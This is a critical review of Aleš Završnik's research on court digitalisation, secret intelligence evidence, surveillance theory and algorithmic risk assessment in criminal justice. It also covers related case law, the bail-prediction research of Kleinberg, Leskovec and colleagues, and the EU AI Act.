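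Video hearings spread during the pandemic, and later spread further because prisons lacked the staff to take remand prisoners to court. People with disabilities were among the strongest supporters, especially those who have difficulty travelling in winter or depend on breathing equipment. One of them warned that courts must not use video links as an excuse to leave their buildings inaccessible. Attorneys found it harder to talk to a client over video, though one saw more advantages than drawbacks. Attorneys were much more suspicious of informants who testified remotely with their face and voice disguised. Dropped connections and sound that did not match the picture disrupted hearings.

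The researchers also asked whether courts should use social media. All respondents recognised that the public had a negative attitude towards the courts. Most favoured courts using social media, though some of them wanted courts to post only general information and stay out of arguments. One attorney thought courts should explain acquittals in simple terms, since people otherwise assume that the judges are corrupt. The minority who opposed the idea worried about trolls, bots and endless debates.

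Završnik and colleagues interpret these results as technological solutionism, the habit of treating technology as the remedy for problems that have other causes. The recording of hearings is a good example, because it solved one problem but created a backlog of typing and led to demand for new software. They recommended training, a single strategy for digitalisation, and consultation with users before a system is built. Court staff had also asked to be consulted.

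Some of their other interpretations are less convincing. They criticised the belief that a technological future is inevitable, citing several users' remark that technology is here to stay, but their own conclusion called digitalisation "unavoidable and largely beneficial". They also warned that speech-to-text tools replace a witness's own words with formal language. The respondents complained of nearly the opposite, that transcripts now contain too much of what people said. In the past, it was the judge's dictated summary that replaced people's words.

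The only judges among the listed groups had been in office for three years or less, but several of the harshest remarks were about older judges who could not type or write emails. The older judges might have blamed the equipment, or defended paper as a better way to work through a long case. The study also did not measure how long cases took, so it does not show whether recording saves time overall.

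The participants discussed AI, but the authors described this discussion as largely hypothetical because the courts had so little of it. They expected AI to meet the same practical obstacles as the earlier tools. Old computers and poor training would probably hinder AI too, but experience with electronic files is weak evidence of how people would react to software that recommends sentences or scores defendants.

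In both the student survey and the court study, people often accepted a technology they had doubts about when it gave them something useful, whether a discount or a hearing they could attend from home. Their acceptance does not show that a program is accurate or fair, and none of these studies tested whether one was. The article gives no error rate for Tipko, the automated tool that court users discussed most, either for standard Slovenian or for the dialects that typists find difficult.

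## Legal and theoretical arguments about surveillance and algorithms

Završnik's objection to algorithms in court grew out of an older objection to secret evidence. In both cases, people may lose their liberty because of information they cannot examine.

### Secret information in criminal trials

Završnik's *Blurring the Line between Law Enforcement and Intelligence* (2013) examines what happens when police and prosecutors use information from intelligence services. Police follow the rules of criminal procedure, and courts can check how they obtained their evidence. Intelligence services watch for threats to national security with more secrecy and much lighter supervision, so courts traditionally did not accept their findings as evidence. After the terrorist attacks in New York, Madrid and London, police and intelligence services began to share more information and work in similar ways.

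Završnik, following the legal scholar Vervaele, described three ways intelligence enters a criminal case. The police may treat it as a lead and then gather their own evidence, which hardly anyone objects to. They may also use it to show reasonable suspicion for an arrest or a search. Vervaele called this "information laundering", because one body collects the information and another supplies it, with its origin hidden behind "confidential sources". Third, the prosecution may present intelligence directly as evidence, sometimes at a hearing without the defence.

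One of his Slovenian examples began with a secret 1993 agreement between the Interior Ministry and SOVA. A court had ordered surveillance of a suspected drug trafficker's telecommunications. The law required the police to carry it out, but SOVA did it because the police lacked suitable equipment. The Constitutional Court held that this violated the suspect's privacy, even though a court had ordered the surveillance, and excluded the recordings from his new trial.

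However, the courts did not demand full disclosure. In 2011 the Constitutional Court accepted that the prosecution may withhold evidence when necessary and proportionate to protect national security, witnesses at risk or police methods. It objected to letting the interior minister decide and gave that decision to the president of the Court of Appeal, who would notify the defence and hold a closed hearing. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Davis and Rowe v. the United Kingdom* (2000). It found the trial unfair because the prosecution had withheld relevant evidence without telling the judge. In a 1990 case about terrorism suspects, it had allowed the government to protect its sources but required at least some facts to show that the suspicion was reasonable.

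Završnik concluded that the legal line between police and intelligence should be "as absolute as possible", although he also thought that sealing the agencies off from each other makes both less effective. The two positions are compatible if the line applies only to evidence in court, not to every exchange of information, and the case law supports this narrower rule. He analysed leading judgments but did not count how often intelligence reaches a trial, so it is harder to tell how serious the problem is in practice. He also noted that gaining powers of domestic surveillance in 2003 brought SOVA under the supervision of the president of the Supreme Court.

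### Why he considers the technology political

In earlier work, Završnik (2010) reviewed theories of surveillance that went beyond Michel Foucault's model of a prison whose inmates behave because a guard may be watching. One of these theories describes "actuarial" control, in which institutions manage whole groups by their statistical risk, much as insurers do.

According to COBISS, he argued during his surveillance project that technology is "inescapably political in its uses". A surveillance system that protects an unequal environment can also reinforce the inequality. He thought such systems were creating a model of pre-emptive justice, in which the authorities act on a prediction before anyone has committed an offence.

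His later articles describe how this could happen in policing. The police watch "risky" groups more closely and therefore discover more of their offences, then use the new records to justify watching them further. In 2020 he added that under-policing was an even more serious problem. Programs that send patrols to places with a lot of recorded crime do nothing about the financial dealings of respected professionals. Predictive software therefore gives the authorities another reason to overlook the kind of offender Pečar wrote about.

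### Algorithmic surveillance, 2017

Završnik (2017) extended these concerns to the courts in a Slovenian article titled "Algorithmic surveillance". He began by calling it a fiction that researchers with enough data can rely on the patterns they find and no longer need a theory, as big data enthusiasts often claim. He argued that this idea appeals to the authorities because it turns crime into a problem of computing capacity and lets them avoid asking what causes crime or whose interests their response serves.

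Završnik found that courts and other justice bodies use predictions when deciding on pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole. His most detailed example was the supervision of released offenders in Philadelphia, where 295 probation staff were responsible for almost 50,000 people. Before each person left prison, a program rated their risk of reoffending within two years as low, medium or high. An officer with low-risk cases supervised up to 400 people, while one with high-risk cases had only 50.

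The first version of the program used 100,000 completed cases and 36 predictors, including age, sex, neighbourhood and criminal record. Past offences predicted future ones poorly. The person's age and sex at the first offence, and the time between offences, were better predictors, but someone leaving prison cannot change any of them.

Završnik considered such tools appropriate if they reduced differences between courts and led to better explanations of sentences, but not if judges had to follow them. He also worried that a judge who relies on a program can pass part of the blame to the people who built it, and he cited research suggesting that judges welcome this.

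He also explained why a method that works in business can do harm in a court. Even if 80% of the people in a postal district took part in crime, this would not show that a particular resident did. An advertiser who mistakes a fact about a group for a fact about one person loses some money, but a court that does so may take away an innocent person's freedom. The point is sound, though judges who don't use a computer also have to guess what the people they detain would do.

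The political part of the article is weaker. Završnik argued that "algocracy", the writer Evgeny Morozov's word for rule by algorithms, is replacing democracy, and he attributed the result of the 2016 US presidential election to the power of data. But one of his explanations was that Hillary Clinton's campaign had trusted its own algorithm, Ada, too much. If so, the election also shows that data analysis can badly mislead its users.

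### From legal categories to data

In *Algorithmic justice*, first published online in 2019, Završnik (2021) argued that mathematics now offers a new language for understanding and responding to crime. He described how new algorithmic tools change what counts as knowledge about crime, and how acting on this knowledge violates the established rules of criminal procedure. He also argued that the tools abolish "subjectivity and case-specific narratives".

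In the slides for a talk he gave the year before, *A.I. and Criminal Justice*, Završnik (2018) contrasted the new terms "person of interest" and "escalating behavior" with the older "suspect" and "criminal behavior". The older terms have legal tests attached. The police need certain grounds to treat someone as a suspect, but they can call anyone a person of interest. In his view, the new terms let the police direct their attention at people against whom the evidence meets none of the usual standards of proof.

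One of Završnik's examples is a study in which Wu and Zhang trained a program on photographs of 1,856 people, half of them convicted of crimes. They reported that three features predicted criminality: the curve of the lips, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and an angle between the nose and mouth. In *Criminal justice, artificial intelligence systems, and human rights*, Završnik (2020) called this "algorithmic phrenology", after the nineteenth-century practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Wu and Zhang had assumed that criminality is inborn and that courts detect it reliably. But a conviction also depends on what the law prohibits, whom the police investigate and which cases prosecutors pursue. Wu and Zhang later admitted that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight on our part".

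The objection about convictions also applies, in a milder form, to ordinary risk assessment tools, which do not use faces but learn from similar records. A tool trained on arrests predicts who will be arrested again, which is not quite the same as predicting who will offend again.

The loss of narrative follows from how these tools work. A defendant can tell a judge that he missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital. A program that records only the number of missed hearings will give him the same score as someone who ran away. Its developers could add a field for illness, but Završnik argued that however many fields they add, the next case may depend on something they had not thought of. Recognizing that a circumstance is new and changes the case takes human judgment. Judges can miss such things too, but the defendant or a lawyer can at least raise them.

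### The right to challenge a score

Završnik's most developed legal argument is in his 2020 article in the legal journal *ERA Forum*. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to take an effective part in their trial and to question the witnesses against them. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "witness" broadly enough to include experts, and has sometimes applied the same protection to documents and computer files. Završnik argued that this protection should also cover risk scores.

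Završnik returned to the problem of secret evidence by comparing an opaque program to an anonymous witness. In both cases, the court hears the conclusion but the defence cannot find out how reliable it is. Courts may use anonymous witnesses only as a last resort and with safeguards that keep the defendant from being disadvantaged. He wanted the same rule for opaque AI systems, and a right to examine the data and method behind a score.

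In Kansas, for example, a district court used the Level of Service Inventory-Revised assessment to decide the conditions of John Keith Walls's probation, but refused to let him see all of it. In 2017 the Court of Appeals of Kansas held that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge the accuracy of information that the court had to rely on. A defendant who sees only the total score could not notice, for instance, that the assessment wrongly lists an extra conviction. The court followed an earlier ruling by the state's Supreme Court that defendants must have an effective opportunity to rebut allegations likely to affect their sentence.

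Završnik contrasted this with *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, because the score was not the only basis for the decision. He described it as a parole case, but Loomis was challenging his sentence. He thought the court had underestimated automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. Because of this bias, judges may rarely depart from a score even when they are free to.

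The Walls ruling supports only part of Završnik's position, which is that convicted people should be able to question the whole model, from its data to its design. Seeing the full assessment helps a person correct wrong entries, but it does not show whether the tool gives each entry a sensible weight. The European part of his argument relies on judgments that are mostly about evidence for a conviction, while the tools he described mainly inform decisions about bail, punishment and release. He did not explain in detail why the same protection should apply to those decisions.

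He saw other rights at risk as well. The presumption of innocence means that the police should not target people because of who their friends are, but this happened to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old American, after a program analysed his acquaintances and neighbourhood. Defendants also have a right to a judge chosen by rules fixed in advance. Georgia, Poland, Serbia and Slovakia used software to assign cases, and a study he cited found that none of them allowed access to the algorithm or source code. Outsiders therefore could not check whether cases were assigned at random.

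In 2017 Završnik recommended building privacy into the design of systems and assessing their likely effects on privacy before anyone uses them. He also wanted algorithms to be transparent, and people to learn enough about code to criticise and change it. In 2020 he called on lawyers and social scientists to work more closely with computer scientists. But he also wrote that transparency was, for the time being, "not much more than an illusion", because even the builders of some machine learning systems cannot follow how they work. By his own standard, courts should hardly ever use such systems, though a simple points table that the defence can check might be acceptable.

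### Can a computer decide better than a judge?

The strongest evidence against Završnik's position comes from research on bail by Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues. Leskovec presented it at the 2015 colloquium in Ljubljana, and Završnik reported the design in his 2017 article. The research used two datasets, one of about a million federal cases and the other of 360,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges in Kentucky released 73% of defendants on average, and 17% of those released committed another offence or failed to appear in court.

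The researchers gave a program roughly 40 facts on each case, such as the defendant's age at first arrest, the seriousness of the charge and previous convictions. At every release rate they tried, the program could release the same share of defendants with fewer failures. Završnik did not report the size of the improvement, which is important for deciding how much weight to give his objections.

He acknowledged that the result seemed persuasive, but argued that better predictions could still produce less just decisions. An individual case may contain a decisive fact that is not among the 40, but the judges could take such facts into account and still predicted these outcomes less well overall than the program.

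He also raised the problem of selective labels. Researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. A partial solution is possible when judges receive similar cases but some are more lenient than others. Researchers can start with the people whom a lenient judge released and use the program to select which of them to detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then know the outcome for everyone the program would release. The method does not help with the kinds of defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

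His better argument is that the study treated every new offence or missed hearing as a judge's mistaken prediction, when a judge may release someone despite a known risk, perhaps because the charge is minor or the defendant has children to look after. The researchers themselves pointed out that judges may have wider aims than the program was designed for. Završnik added that reducing crime is only one goal of criminal justice, and that a fair procedure matters as much. The study can't settle that question. But a fair procedure does not require courts to ignore a good prediction, and a program that the defence could inspect would meet much of his objection. No reply to him from the bail researchers has been found.

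In 2020 Završnik accepted that removing human discretion can reduce bias, and cited the finding that disadvantaged African Americans might prefer a computer to a human judge if they regarded the courts as discriminatory. But he also concluded from Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare in the United States that officials need some freedom to bend rules when circumstances require it.

### European rules and public work

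EU law now addresses some of these concerns. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover predictions about places or tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. The Act classes as high-risk many other police systems and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. High-risk systems are subject to requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

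The law on defence rights is less settled. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* proposes that the EU adapt the standards, that developers build them into the technology, and that national authorities enforce them. This is close to Završnik's view that protection should begin at the design stage.

On 27 June 2018, Završnik presented his arguments in Strasbourg at a session on AI and judicial systems held by the Council of Europe's CEPEJ commission. The European examples in his slides included Precobs, a crime prediction program used in Zürich and Munich, and the Slovenian police's analysis of Twitter. He also asked whether removing bias from algorithms is possible, or even desirable.

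At the end of that year CEPEJ adopted the ethical charter he had helped to prepare, though it is unclear which parts he worked on. IDSF also lists him as a member of the expert group on AI and criminal law under the Council's committee on crime problems, but his contribution to that group is not on record either.

After he became director of the Institute, Završnik used his 2017 theme for a talk subtitled "from the rule of law to the rule of algorithms?", according to *Democracy or algocracy*, an undated GOV.SI speaker sheet.

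He has written little about more advanced AI. In 2017 he warned that AI might eventually remove human control from decisions altogether, a possibility that some experts considered real. He compared this to the shift from remotely piloted drones to weapons that select their own targets. Since 2024 he has worked on projects involving large language models, but no statement of his own views on generative AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found.
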